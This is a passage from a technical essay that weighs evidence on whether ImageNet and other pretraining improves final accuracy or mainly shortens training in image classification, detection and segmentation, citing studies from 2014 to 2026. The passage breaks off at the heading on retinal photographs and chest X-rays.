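With 1,000 training images, the detector trained from scratch took longer but eventually matched the pretrained detector's training loss, the measure of error on the training images themselves. On new images, it scored only about a third as high. A network with tens of millions of weights can fit 1,000 photographs in many ways, and most of them rely on accidents, such as a particular background behind the only three giraffes. These solutions can have the same training loss as better ones. With 100,000 images, an accidental rule soon fails on other training images, so training removes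 it. A pretrained network starts with filters that already work on more than a million photographs, so it needs to learn fewer new rules from the 1,000 images.

This part of the result fits the view that ImageNet features are general, since they make up for a shortage of target images. The two views disagree only about large target sets.

### More labels, stronger augmentation and self-training

In *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020) tested whether pretraining becomes less useful as training on the target data improves. They varied the number of labelled COCO images and the strength of augmentation, meaning random changes to the training images. The weakest setting only flipped, cropped and slightly resized images. The strongest added random distortions and resized images to between half and double their normal size. They used EfficientNet-B7 as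 the backbone, which is much more accurate on ImageNet than ResNet-50, and trained every detector until further training stopped helping.

They also compared pretraining with self-training, another way to use ImageNet's images. A "teacher" detector learns from the labelled COCO images and then draws boxes on ImageNet photographs, without using their original labels. A "student" detector trains on both sets together, treating the teacher's confident boxes as correct. The ImageNet images are therefore labelled for object detection, the task the student has to do.

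| COCO images used | Augmentation | From scratch | ImageNet weights | Self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Strongest | 30.7 | 33.3 | 34.1 |
| 50% | Strongest | 39.6 | 38.8 | 41.4 |
| 100% | Strongest | 44.3 | 43.3 | 45.6 |
| 100% | Weakest | 39.2 | 39.5 | 40.9 |

With all of COCO, pretraining raised the score by 0.3 points under weak augmentation but lowered it by 1 point under the strongest. It also lowered the score by 0.7 and 0.8 points at the two intermediate settings, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the losses. Self-supervised weights from SimCLR, which learns by matching altered copies of a photograph, did no better than supervised ones. On a ResNet-50, both scored 40.4, against 41.1 from scratch.

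Self-training helped in every row. Zoph and colleagues suggested that pretraining isn't adapted to the later task, so a network that learns to classify may discard information about position that a detector needs. One of their experiments supports this. They trained a detector from random weights on 20% of COCO and on ImageNet classification at the same time, and it scored 2.9 points higher than a detector trained on the COCO data alone. Pretraining gave a slightly smaller gain of 2.6 points. The joint training used 19 passes over ImageNet, compared with 350 for pretraining.

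In the 20% row, pretraining still added 2.6 points with almost 24,000 COCO images, whereas He and colleagues' ResNet-50 trained from scratch matched its pretrained counterpart with only 10,000. Zoph and colleagues used a different backbone, a different detector and stronger augmentation, any of which could have changed the number of images needed. The figure of 10,000 is therefore best treated as a result for one detector.

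Zoph and colleagues found that pretraining was essential when there were very few labels. They trained networks to label every pixel in PASCAL photographs, using about 1,500 training images. The mean intersection over union was 41.5 without pretraining and at least 85.2 with it. Fine-tuning was also 1.3 to 8 times faster than training from scratch, and self-training was slower than fine-tuning.

### Vision transformers and the effect of the pretraining task

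Three years after the first study, He, Girshick and Dollár worked with Li, Xie and colleagues on a similar one, *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers* (2021). They trained Mask R-CNN on COCO with base-size and large vision transformers, using five sets of starting weights. For each set, they tuned the learning rate and regularisation (measures against overfitting) and reported the best result from several schedules: 25, 50 or 100 passes over COCO for pretrained weights, and 100, 200 or 400 for random ones.

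| Starting weights | How the network learned them | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No pretraining | 48.9 | 50.7 |
| Supervised | ImageNet-1k labels | 47.9 | 49.3 |
| MoCo v3 | Matching two altered copies of an image | 47.9 | 49.3 |
| BEiT | Filling in hidden patches | 49.8 | 53.3 |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 50.3 | 53.3 |

All the pretrained networks trained about four times faster than the randomly initialised ones. Networks with supervised weights had lower final accuracy than randomly initialised ones, by 1.0 point at the base size and 1.4 points at the large size, which is consistent with Zoph and colleagues' results. MoCo v3, a relative of SimCLR, did no better than supervised weights.

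BEiT and MAE both did better than random initialisation, and MAE's lead grew from 1.4 points in the base size to 2.6 in the large. MAE is the cleaner case because BEiT relies on a separate network trained on about 250 million other images. MAE used the same ImageNet-1k photographs as supervised pretraining, without their labels, yet in the large size it produced a detector 4 points better than supervised pretraining did. So pretraining on ImageNet's images can raise final accuracy on COCO, and the earlier ties and losses came at least partly from the pretraining task.

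An analysis of the detectors' errors supports this. Once a detector had placed a box correctly, it classified the object about equally well whichever of the five starting points it used. Detectors that started from MAE or BEiT weights missed fewer objects and placed boxes more accurately. A network has to keep track of where things are to fill in a hidden patch, but it can often recognise a dog without doing so.

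These gains required long pretraining. The MAE weights came from 1,600 passes over ImageNet. Li and colleagues found that most of the benefit had arrived by 800, but that is still many more than the 100 that He and colleagues counted. Anyone who had to do this pretraining would gain accuracy by using more computation, rather than save time.

### Training from scratch in 2025 and 2026

Detectors built for speed still show the pattern seen in 2018. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of a detector family widely used in industry. Its small model, trained from scratch on COCO, scored 47.0 after 600 passes with a standard optimiser and 47.4 after 500 with a new one. Pretraining on Objects365, another collection of photographs with labelled boxes, added only 0.3 or 0.4 points, depending on the model's output mode. The released small model was trained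 for 150 passes over Objects365 and then 70 over COCO. Objects365 was made for detection, so it should suit COCO better than ImageNet's class labels do, which makes the small gain stronger evidence that pretraining adds little accuracy.

Other detectors depend more on their starting weights. In *Revisiting Real-Time Detection Transformer with Efficient Encoder Design*, Huang, Kane and colleagues (2026) took a detector whose backbone is normally pretrained on about 5 million images, partly by imitating another network. When they pretrained the backbone on ImageNet-1k alone, the detector's COCO score fell from 53.4 to 51.6. They then designed a new network that reached 54.3 with ImageNet-1k alone, so in this case a better design helped more than the extra pretraining. The 2025 paper on another detector, *RF-DETR*, reports that replacing CAEv2 pretrained backbone weights with DINOv2 weights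 improved the result by 2%. Both comparisons are between pretrained networks, so they don't show what very long training from scratch would achieve.

The highest scores now come from networks too large to train on COCO alone. The DINOv3 detector of Siméoni and colleagues, which scored 66.1, finished its training with 12 passes over COCO. The ResNeXt-152 that He and colleagues trained from scratch scored 50.9. Detectors have changed a lot since 2018, so pretraining does not explain the whole difference. But it is hard to see how anyone could train a network of DINOv3's size from scratch on COCO's 118,000 photographs, so at that size pretraining does more than save time.

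The best recent evidence against the time-saving view concerns classification. Graemer and Di Caprio (2026), in *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification*, trained networks to recognise eight cell lines in microscope images, using a dataset of about 1.2 million pictures of single cells. They allowed networks with random weights up to 200 passes and pretrained ones up to 50, and they stopped a run early only if it had ceased to improve. Each result is the average of three runs:

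| Network | From scratch | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B5 | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Vision transformer (base size) | 87.8% | 90.5% |

A pretrained EfficientNet-B0, with 4 million weights, reached 90.0% and beat the B5 trained from scratch, which has 28 million. Microscope images look nothing like ImageNet photographs, and the target set is about as large as ImageNet-1k, so we would expect a tie if pretraining mostly saved training time.

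This result calls for caution because Graemer and Di Caprio used only flips and small rotations as augmentation, and the experiments of Zoph and colleagues suggest that stronger augmentation helps networks trained from scratch most. All the networks also shared one learning rate. The 1.2 million cells come from only 5,239 microscope images, so they vary less than one would expect from their number. Even so, the gap is several times larger than the variation between runs, and nobody has shown that a better recipe would close it. He and colleagues argued that ImageNet helps less when position matters more than category, and telling cell lines apart is purely a classification task.

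How much pretraining helps also depends on the size of the network and on what it has to find:

- Muralidharan, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Helps When Capacity Allows*, shrank two families of efficient networks to as few as 17,000 weights. They trained them on colour photographs and tested them on infrared ones. ImageNet weights helped the larger networks, but below about 100,000 weights the gain was no longer consistent.
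- *MedNeXt-v2* (2025) reports that, in three-dimensional medical scans, pretraining raised the overlap between predicted and true tumour regions by more than 2 points. For healthy organs, larger networks gained little or nothing.

### What most users need

Critics of He and colleagues usually accept their result but question how often its conditions hold. Few people who need an image classifier or a detector have 10,000 labelled images with seven boxes each, or eight processors they can use for 540,000 steps. They may have a few hundred or a few thousand images and one computer. The faster start from pretraining can let them try five ideas in a week instead of one. Pretraining also gives them a better model when their dataset is as small as those on which training from scratch on COCO broke down.

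Recent experiments support the reply. Muralidharan and colleagues varied the share of training images from 25% to 100%. Most of their smaller pretrained networks reached their best score with about half the images, while the same networks trained from scratch needed all of them to come close. The test somewhat favoured pretraining, since both kinds of network trained for the same number of passes through the data. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026), a study of automatic wildlife photographs, reports that ImageNet pretraining raised accuracy and shortened training, and recommends that practitioners fine-tune such models on their own images. Further pretraining on Snapshot Serengeti, a large wildlife collection, reduced the number of passes but did not improve accuracy.

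Faster training is also the least disputed benefit of pretraining. Kornblith and colleagues found that pretraining sped up classification training about 17-fold on average but barely improved final accuracy on some fine-grained datasets. Some of the speed-up may come from the scale of the pretrained weights rather than the features they encode.

He and colleagues conceded most of this. They called ImageNet pretraining helpful because it shortens research and doesn't have to be repeated, and they expected it to remain in use for some time. They also suggested that labelling target images may be a better use of money than collecting a larger general dataset. Someone with 3,500 labelled images could start from ImageNet weights now and label more images for the next version. In the COCO experiments, going from 3,500 images to 10,000 raised the pretrained detector's score from 16.0 to 26.0, a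 bigger gain than pretraining gave at any training set size.

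## The view that general features still need adapting to the domain

Extra target images raise accuracy partly because fine-tuning on them changes the features. People who hold a third view think this change is necessary. They accept that features learned on ImageNet, or on a larger general collection, are a good start for almost any task. But they argue that these features leave out details that matter in a particular field, which a network can learn only from that field's own images. Most people who hold this view work with images unlike everyday photographs, such as microscope slides, medical scans or satellite pictures.

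### The argument in four steps

1. Training preserves the distinctions that reduce a network's error on its training task, and it may lose others.
2. A new field can depend on distinctions that did not help with the training task.
3. No classifier on frozen features can recover a distinction that the features have lost.
4. The best result in that field therefore requires target data to change the features.

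There is good evidence for step 1. A network that only has to sort images into a fixed list of classes gains nothing from details that do not separate those classes. *LAVA* (2022) gives some odd examples of the result. It found that the ImageNet photographs with the most similar features to a clip-art Mona Lisa were of book jackets, and those with the most similar features to a clip-art wheel were of domes.

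Self-supervised training uses no labels but has a similar problem. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR and MoCo train a network to match altered copies of the same image, and if an easy cue is enough to match them, the network may never learn a harder one. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) proves, for a simplified model, that this can happen when the alterations preserve irrelevant features better than relevant ones. For example, a network trained to match copies with different colours learns to ignore colour, which is harmless for recognising dogs but not for reading tissue slides, where dyes mark different structures.

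These losses are usually partial. Huh and colleagues found that a network pretrained on 127 coarse classes still grouped images by ImageNet's fine classes fairly well. The training task also matters. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) reports that adding a predictive task to contrastive learning preserves more of the useful information.

ImageNet has a few broad classes for aircraft, such as "airliner" and "airship", whereas the FGVC Aircraft dataset divides them into 100 models, such as the Boeing 737-700. Ngiam, Peng and colleagues argue in *Domain Adaptive Transfer Learning with Specialist Models* (2018) that ImageNet training teaches a network to group different makes of aircraft together, when the new task requires telling them apart.

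### When two cell types get the same features

Step 3 is a matter of logic. Suppose a biologist has microscope images of two equally common cell types, A and B, and the only difference is that B cells contain a few tiny granules. Pretraining never required the network to detect such granules, so it gives every cell the same feature vector. Any classifier that works from this vector, however complicated, must then give the same answer for every cell, so its accuracy is exactly 50%. A person looking at the images can tell the two types apart perfectly.

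The general rule is the data-processing inequality from information theory. Let Y be the cell type, X the image and Z the features computed from the image. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures, in bits, how much the image reveals about the type. The inequality is:

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

Processing an image can preserve or lose information about the type, but it can never add any. In the example, I(Y; X) is 1 bit and I(Y; Z) is 0. If the loss is only partial, with features that are identical for 20% of the cells and separate the rest perfectly, the best possible accuracy is 80% plus half of 20%, or 90%.

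Real networks rarely lose a distinction so completely. Two different images almost never produce exactly the same 2,048 numbers, and the granules may still cause tiny differences in several of them. A classifier could in principle use those differences, but might need thousands of labelled cells to separate them from noise. A low linear-probe score is therefore weak evidence that information is missing. The 59.5% that Kornblith and colleagues got on Stanford Cars could mean that the features lack the details that distinguish car models, or that they hold those details in a form a linear classifier cannot use.

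The details may also survive in lower layers of the network. *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (2024) shows that these layers can hold distinctions within a class that the final layer has lost. An engineer could recover the granules from such a layer without changing any pretrained weights. So step 3 is true of whichever feature vector the engineer uses, but it does not imply that the whole network has lost the information.

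### A weak and a strong reading

Step 4 can mean two things. The weaker reading is that an engineer should fine-tune the pretrained weights on labelled target images instead of freezing them. Few researchers dispute this when there are enough labels. Fine-tuning beat frozen features by 32 points on Stanford Cars, 13 on galaxy images and 8 in R-CNN.

On the strong reading of this view, fine-tuning a general model is not enough, and the pretraining itself should use images from the field. The four steps do not establish this recommendation, which takes far more resources to follow. Fine-tuning can already change every weight using target data, so it might restore whatever general pretraining lost.

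A linear probe cannot settle the matter because it keeps the general model's features frozen. A more useful experiment is to fine-tune two networks on the same labelled images, one pretrained on general images and the other on images from the field. If the second still does better, that supports the strong reading.

Researchers adapt features in four main ways:

| Form of adaptation | Target data required | What it changes |
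|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Labelled images | The pretrained weights, while the network learns the task |
| Choosing the source data | A sample of target images | Which images the network pretrains on |
| Continued pretraining | Unlabelled images, often thousands | The pretrained weights, before fine-tuning |
| Training a specialised model | A large collection from the field | Everything, since pretraining starts from random weights |

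The weak reading requires only fine-tuning. The other three forms of adaptation make sense mainly if the strong reading is right, and engineers normally fine-tune after using them too.

### Choosing pretraining images that resemble the target

Cui, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Fine-Grained Categorization and Domain-Specific Transfer Learning*, compared ImageNet with iNaturalist 2017, a collection of about 675,000 photographs of 5,089 kinds of plants, animals and other organisms. They pretrained an Inception-v3, a network about the size of ResNet-50, on each collection and on both together, then fine-tuned all its layers on several smaller datasets.

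They also built a pretraining set to suit the target datasets. They averaged the features of each category and used the Earth Mover's Distance to measure how close two datasets are. If each category is a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to turn one dataset's piles into the other's, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by the distance it travels. They then ranked the ImageNet and iNaturalist categories by closeness to each target dataset and kept 585 of them. The table shows top-1 accuracies in percent.

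| Pretraining images | Birds, 200 species | Dogs, 120 breeds | Car models | Aircraft models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 82.8 | 84.2 | 91.3 | 85.5 |
| iNaturalist | 89.3 | 78.5 | 88.3 | 82.6 |
| Both, 6,089 classes | 85.8 | 82.4 | 91.4 | 85.2 |
| The 585 closest classes | 88.8 | 85.2 | 90.6 | 86.1 |

iNaturalist is better for birds and ImageNet is better for dogs, which is what their contents would suggest. More surprisingly, pretraining on both gave a result between the two for birds, dogs and aircraft. The combined set contains every bird photograph in iNaturalist, yet it was 3.4 points worse for birds than iNaturalist alone. If pretraining simply accumulated general features, adding ImageNet should not have hurt.

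Ngiam and colleagues found the same effect on a much larger scale. They used JFT, a collection inside Google with 300 million images and 18,291 classes, and adjusted the mix of images for each target:

1. They trained a network on all of JFT.
2. They ran the target images through it and averaged the predicted probabilities for each JFT class. This estimates how common each class would be among the target images, P_t(y), and needs no target labels.
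3. They divided this by the class's share of JFT, P_s(y). If "sparrow" had an average probability of 2% on the target images but made up 0.01% of JFT, its weight would be 200.
4. They drew 80 million images from JFT in proportion to these weights, with repeats, and pretrained a new network on them.
5. They fine-tuned that network on the labelled target images.

They first removed about 48,000 near-copies of target images from JFT, because these would have given the pretrained networks an unfair advantage. The scores below are for an Inception-v3, averaged over five fine-tuning runs.

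| Pretraining images | Birds, 500 species | Pets | Car models | Aircraft models | Dishes of food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of JFT | 74.2 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 88.2 | 88.6 |
| Only JFT's birds | 80.7 | 86.4 | 88.1 | 74.9 | 87.5 |
| Only JFT's cars | 73.4 | 79.8 | 96.0 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| JFT weighted towards the target | 81.7 | 97.1 | 95.7 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| ImageNet-1k | 77.2 | 93.3 | 91.5 | 88.8 | 88.7 |
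| None (random weights) | 75.2 | 80.8 | 92.1 | 88.3 | 86.4 |

Pretraining on all 300 million images was slightly worse than no pretraining for birds and no better for aircraft. For aircraft, pretraining on cars was six points worse than starting from random weights, even though cars and aircraft are both vehicles. Fine-tuning on aircraft ran for 20,000 steps of 256 images, or more than 700 passes through the training set, so a short schedule is unlikely to explain the aircraft results. These results support the strong reading, because the networks still differed after fine-tuning on identical labels.

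Part of the gap may come from the length of pretraining. Every Inception-v3 was pretrained for two million steps, which is about seven passes through all of JFT but about 26 through a set of 80 million images. Ngiam and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate test on the pets dataset, using three sets of 80 million images from the same 4,000 JFT classes and changing only the class weights. Accuracy was 97.1% with the calculated weights, 95.3% with equal weights, and 84.9% with reversed weights, which made the least relevant classes the most common.

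The two studies disagree about food. Cui and colleagues got between 88.4% and 88.8% on a dataset of 101 dishes whichever collection they pretrained on, and suggested that its 750 training images per class made pretraining almost irrelevant. Ngiam and colleagues reached 94.1% on the same dataset with the same network design by pretraining on images from JFT, which has 18.4 million food images. The more likely explanation is therefore that neither ImageNet nor iNaturalist had suitable food images. Similar results from those two general collections don't rule out better results from one closer to food.

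Source selection can only use what the large collection contains. When Ngiam and colleagues reweighted ImageNet instead of JFT, accuracy on aircraft fell from 88.8% to 87.8%, since ImageNet has no aircraft models to emphasise. The method also needs a separate pretraining run for each new target. *Scalable Transfer Learning with Expert Models* (2020) proposes training a few hundred specialised models once and picking the most suitable one for each task, and reports that this is 500 to 1,000 times faster than retraining on reweighted images.

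### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining needs no access to the original collection. An engineer downloads a general model and runs more self-supervised training on unlabelled images from the field, then fine-tunes as usual. Reed, Yue and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Pretraining Improves Self-Supervised Pretraining*, tested this on 16 datasets, including aerial photographs, driving scenes, chest X-rays, sketches and clip art. They compared three ways to prepare a ResNet-50, all using MoCo v2:

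- pretraining on ImageNet only
- pretraining on the target images only, from random weights, for up to 400,000 steps
- pretraining on ImageNet, then on the target images for at most 50,000 steps

With a linear probe, continued pretraining did as well as or better than both alternatives on 15 of the 16 datasets. It usually needed only 5,000 steps, which took about five hours on the graphics processor used, whereas 400,000 steps would take 16 days.

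The "15 of 16" includes several ties. Reed and colleagues report clear gains on eight datasets, among them aerial photographs, driving scenes and sketches. On four that were either very similar to ImageNet or had near-perfect results already, continued pretraining was about as good as ImageNet pretraining alone. On the two X-ray datasets, it was about as good as pretraining on the X-rays alone, which took 20 to 40 times as many steps. The exception was a set of black-and-white doodles by internet users, where pretraining on the doodles alone did better than continued pretraining. ImageNet features transferred so badly that even a short run on the doodles from random weights beat them.

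Linear probes provide little evidence about the strong reading, so the results after fine-tuning matter more. With 1,000 labelled images per dataset, continued pretraining again did better on every dataset except the doodles. The benefit was smaller in object detection, where there were many more labels. The table gives the median box AP from three runs.

| Pretraining | PASCAL VOC | BDD (driving scenes) | COCO |
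|---|---|---|---|
| Target images only | 48.4 | 24.3 | 36.0 |
| ImageNet only | 57.0 | 27.1 | 38.0 |
| ImageNet, then target images | 57.1 | 28.1 | 38.4 |

Continued pretraining also helped more when there were fewer labels in a test with 345 classes of object. The networks had plenty of labelled photographs and a few labelled sketches, and had to classify other sketches. Continued pretraining raised accuracy from 41.4% to 50.2% with one labelled sketch per class, and from 62.5% to 64.9% with 68 per class.

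On small datasets, longer pretraining on the target images made the features worse because the network overfitted. For fewer than 10,000 images, Reed and colleagues recommend changing only the scaling weights in the batch normalisation layers, which make up about 0.2% of the network. This worked well with linear probes but never beat full continued pretraining when they fine-tuned the whole network on 1,000 labels.

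Researchers now start from much stronger general models. Sharma and Marin (2026), in *Subimage Overlap Prediction*, trained a small DINOv2 further on about 7,500 aerial images from LandCoverAI, a dataset for mapping buildings, woodland, water and roads. In this self-supervised training, which ran on one modest graphics processor, the model learned to find where in an image a smaller cut-out came from. After fine-tuning on the dataset's labels, it reached a mean intersection over union of 63.6 on test images, compared with 62.7 for the original DINOv2.

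A gain of 0.9 points could easily be noise, but the network also learned faster. After five passes through the labelled images, it scored about 40 on the validation images, while the original scored about 29. The final gap and the difference in speed grew when Sharma and Marin used only half or a quarter of the labels.

The fourth form, training a specialised model from random weights, needs the most images. In Reed and colleagues' experiments, it rarely beat continued pretraining and took far longer. It can still beat frozen ImageNet features, as it did for the galaxy networks trained on 17,700 images. Meta trained its satellite version of DINOv3 from random weights, while MedDINOv3 started from a general model and continued its pretraining on CT scans.

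### The same question for language models

Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) had already run a similar test on a language model in *Don't Stop Pretraining*. They started with RoBERTa, which had learned from 160 gigabytes of varied English text by filling in hidden words, and continued this training on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or Amazon reviews. They then fine-tuned the model on two classification tasks for each kind of text.

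Scores rose on seven of the eight tasks. The largest gains were on the two kinds of scientific text, whose vocabulary differed most from RoBERTa's training data. The score for classifying why one paper cites another rose from 63.0 to 75.4, although that test set has only 139 examples. On a news task with 115,000 labelled examples, the score stayed at 93.9, and RoBERTa's training data already included news.

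Gururangan and colleagues also checked whether extra text of any kind would help. They trained copies of the model on the wrong kind of text, such as reviews for a biomedical task, and most of these did the same as or worse than the original. So the relevance of the extra training mattered more than its length.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

Supporters of adaptation often cite a theorem from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns a classifier h that learns on a source domain S and then has to do the same two-class task on a target domain T:

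target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

Error means the probability of a wrong answer, and the terms on the right are as follows:

- **Source error** is how often h is wrong on source images.
- **d_HΔH(S, T)** is the HΔH-divergence, a measure of how different the domains look to the classifiers under consideration. Call the set of these classifiers H, for example all linear classifiers on a network's features. Take any two of them and measure how often they disagree on source images and how often on target images. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates that any pair produces.
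- **λ** is the joint error of the best shared classifier. It is the lowest sum of source error and target error that a single classifier in H can reach.

Suppose a classifier h is wrong on 5% of source images. Some pair of classifiers disagrees on 10% of source images and 40% of target images, and no other pair has a wider gap, so half the divergence is 30%. The best shared classifier has errors of 2% in each domain, so λ is 4%. The target error of h is then at most 5% + 30% + 4% = 39%.

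The proof compares h with h*, the best shared classifier. On target images, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on target images is at most their rate on source images plus half the divergence. On source images, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error, plus half the divergence, plus λ, the sum of h*'s errors on source and target images.

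Ben-David and colleagues approximate the divergence without target labels by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. If the classifier does poorly, the domains are close. Many methods for unsupervised domain adaptation therefore try to change the features until those of source and target images are similar. But this can make classification worse. In the two-cell example, features that map every image to the same vector make the divergence zero, but every classifier is then wrong half the time in both domains, so λ rises to 1.

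The theorem does not show that adaptation is necessary when target labels exist. It gives only an upper limit on target error, so a classifier with a limit of 39% may have an actual error of 6%. In tests by Ben-David and colleagues on Amazon reviews, the estimated divergence alone was sometimes above one half, so the limit was higher than the error rate of random guessing. More distant product categories did lead to higher error, however.

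The theorem also assumes that the classifier has learned only from source data. An engineer with target labels can train on them directly and measure the error on held-out target images. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse a classifier that learns from a weighted mixture of source and target examples. According to their second bound, once there are enough target labels, the best weight on the source data is zero, even if the source data is unlimited. The number needed depends on the settings, and is about 3,130 target examples with settings close to those of their review experiments.

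Finally, both bounds require the source and target tasks to be the same. Fine-tuning an ImageNet model to classify cell types changes the classes and replaces the output layer, so only the starting weights carry over, and neither bound covers their effect. The first bound is more useful for distribution shift, when the new images are unlabelled.

### Four starting points for cell segmentation

Stillwagon, VandeLoo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models*, ran something close to the experiment that the strong reading needs. Their system, DINOCell, outlines every cell in a microscope image. They expected adaptation to matter, because microscope images have faint edges and unusual shapes. They prepared a base-size vision transformer in four ways:

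- random weights
- self-supervised training on microscope images only
- DINOv2 weights
- DINOv2 weights, then continued pretraining on microscope images

The microscope collection had 130,000 unlabelled images from 63 sources and covered more than 50 cell types. Continued pretraining on it took about 100 hours on eight graphics processors. Stillwagon and colleagues then trained the whole network on labelled images from 15 public datasets, which contain 9,042 images in total. They tested it on held-out images from those datasets and on three other datasets not used in training, two of which they had made themselves. To score it, they matched predicted cells one-to-one with true cells, then divided the area where matched cells overlap by the total area that predicted or true cells cover.

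The table shows the change in this score relative to random weights, in percent.

| Starting weights | Held-out images | HEK cells | N2A cells | Glioma cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope images only | +6.8 | +14.4 | +4.1 | −4.7 |
| DINOv2, then microscope images | +29.5 | +52.3 | +36.0 | +285.5 |

The glioma figure is so large because the network with random weights scored only about 0.19 out of 1 on those images.

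DINOv2 trained without any microscope images did nearly as well as the version adapted to microscopy on the held-out images and on the HEK and N2A cells. On the glioma cells, the adapted version scored 6.5% higher. It also learned slightly faster in the first few passes, but the two soon had similar error. Stillwagon and colleagues found that the two networks had virtually identical representations after fine-tuning. General pretraining therefore accounts for almost all of the gain, even though the paper presents adaptation to microscopy as a central part of its method.

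This result is strong evidence against the strong reading for this task, but it has gaps. The comparison of representations uses colour maps of the main patterns in the features, so it could miss finer differences between networks. The HEK and N2A sets have only five images each and the glioma set has 30, so the 6.5% gain could be either chance or a real advantage on unfamiliar images. The poor result from pretraining on microscope images alone does not rule out specialised models either. The continued pretraining run drew 800,000 images in total, and if the run from random weights was the same size, it was tiny by the standards of self-supervised learning.

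### Does a broad dataset already cover the domain?

The cell study suggests the main objection to the strong reading, which is that a broad enough general dataset may already contain the images a field needs, or similar ones, so pretraining on the field's own images adds little. This would also explain why Reed and colleagues found almost no gain on the datasets most like ImageNet, and why RoBERTa gained nothing on the larger news task.

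Supporters of the strong reading can reply that a network doesn't necessarily learn everything in its training set. JFT has 3.1 million aircraft photographs in 418 classes, yet a network pretrained on all of JFT was no better at identifying aircraft models than one that started from random weights. Ngiam and colleagues suspected that the network lacked the capacity to keep fine details for all 18,291 classes at once.

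Their own results suggest that larger networks have less of this problem. They repeated the experiment with AmoebaNet-B, which has over 550 million weights, and compared all of JFT with JFT weighted towards the target. The weighted set's advantage shrank from 5.9 points to 2.3 on aircraft and from 7.5 to 4.8 on birds. It also shrank on pets, cars and food, but remained on all five. DINOv3 has 12 times as many weights as AmoebaNet-B and learned without labels, so results from 2018 probably overstate how much it would gain from a better-matched training set.

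A broad pretraining collection cannot help with images it barely includes, such as X-rays, where frozen DINOv2 and DINOv3 features did no better than ImageNet ones. If the objection is right, continued pretraining should bring lasting gains on such images, but only a faster start in fields that the general data covers well. The 2026 aerial and cell studies fit the prediction for well-covered fields. Testing the other part would require comparing the same four starting points on images that are rare on the web, while varying the number of labels from a few dozen to many thousands.

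## What is carried over when weights are reused

Pretrained weights differ from random ones in two ways that could help a new network. Their arrangement encodes features, such as filters that respond to edges, and their sizes suit training because pretraining has already adjusted them. Copying the weights carries over both, so a higher score or a shorter training run does not show which one helped.

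People who think ImageNet features are general expect the arrangement of the pretrained weights to matter, an idea called the feature reuse hypothesis. If they are right, pretraining should help most when the new images look like ImageNet's. If the sizes of the weights matter more, pretraining should mainly speed up training, and random weights of the right size should do nearly as well. Researchers have tested these predictions by copying only part of a pretrained network, or by destroying either the arrangement or the sizes of its weights while keeping the other.

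### Copying the first few layers

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, worked with an eight-layer network very close to AlexNet. They divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 images each. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Train one network on A and another on B.
2. Copy the first n layers of network A into a new network, with n from 1 to 7, and give the remaining layers random weights.
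3. Train the new network on B, once with the copied layers frozen and once with all layers free to change.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with layers copied from network B, as a control.

Layers copied from task A and frozen can do badly on task B because A's features do not suit B, or because it is hard to split a trained network and relearn only one part. The control is split in the same way but keeps the same task, so any drop in its performance comes from the split.

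Network B, trained in the normal way, reached 62.5% accuracy on its 500 classes. Copying one or two layers from network A and freezing them barely lowered accuracy. Nearly every network trained on photographs learns similar filters in its first layer. Accuracy dropped slightly with three frozen layers and further with four or more.

With three to five frozen layers, the control also lost accuracy, especially at layers 4 and 5, so most of the loss came from splitting the network. Yosinski and colleagues attributed this to co-adaptation. Neurons in neighbouring layers had learned to rely on one another, and new upper layers could not relearn this arrangement while the lower ones stayed fixed. With six or seven frozen layers, the control recovered nearly all its accuracy, so most of the loss came from features that had specialised in A's classes. A linear probe splits the network just before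 its output layer, where co-adaptation did little harm, so low probe scores, such as the one on Stanford Cars, are more likely to reflect specialised features than a badly placed split.

When all layers could change, the control returned to about the original accuracy. Networks that started from A's layers did better than the one trained only on B, by 1.6% on average across all values of n and by 2.1% when at least five layers came from A. Longer training does not explain the gain, because these networks also beat the fine-tuned control by 1.4% on average. The networks trained on 645,000 labelled target images for about 180 passes, so the result is evidence against the view that pretraining only saves time. Kaiming He and colleagues later found no such gain on COCO, but detection requires locating objects, whereas both halves of ImageNet involve the same kind of classification.

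Random halves of ImageNet are very similar, since each gets roughly half the dogs and half the cats. For a harder test, Yosinski and colleagues separated 551 man-made classes from 449 natural ones. With frozen layers, accuracy dropped 25% by the final layer, against 8% for the random split. Features from the distant task still beat frozen random filters, which gave near-chance accuracy once three or more layers were random. The network with three random layers never converged, so it might have done better with other settings.

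Newer networks show a similar pattern. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports results from linear probes on the layers of a base-size vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The final layers work well for datasets close to the pretraining images, and the middle layers become more useful as the target moves away. After fine-tuning, accuracy rises up to the last layer. The best layer at which to start fine-tuning also depends on the network. In *IRIS* (2026), it was about a quarter of the way up DINOv3, but only a tenth of the way up AIMv2-L, another pretrained transformer.

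### Retinal photographs and chest X-rays

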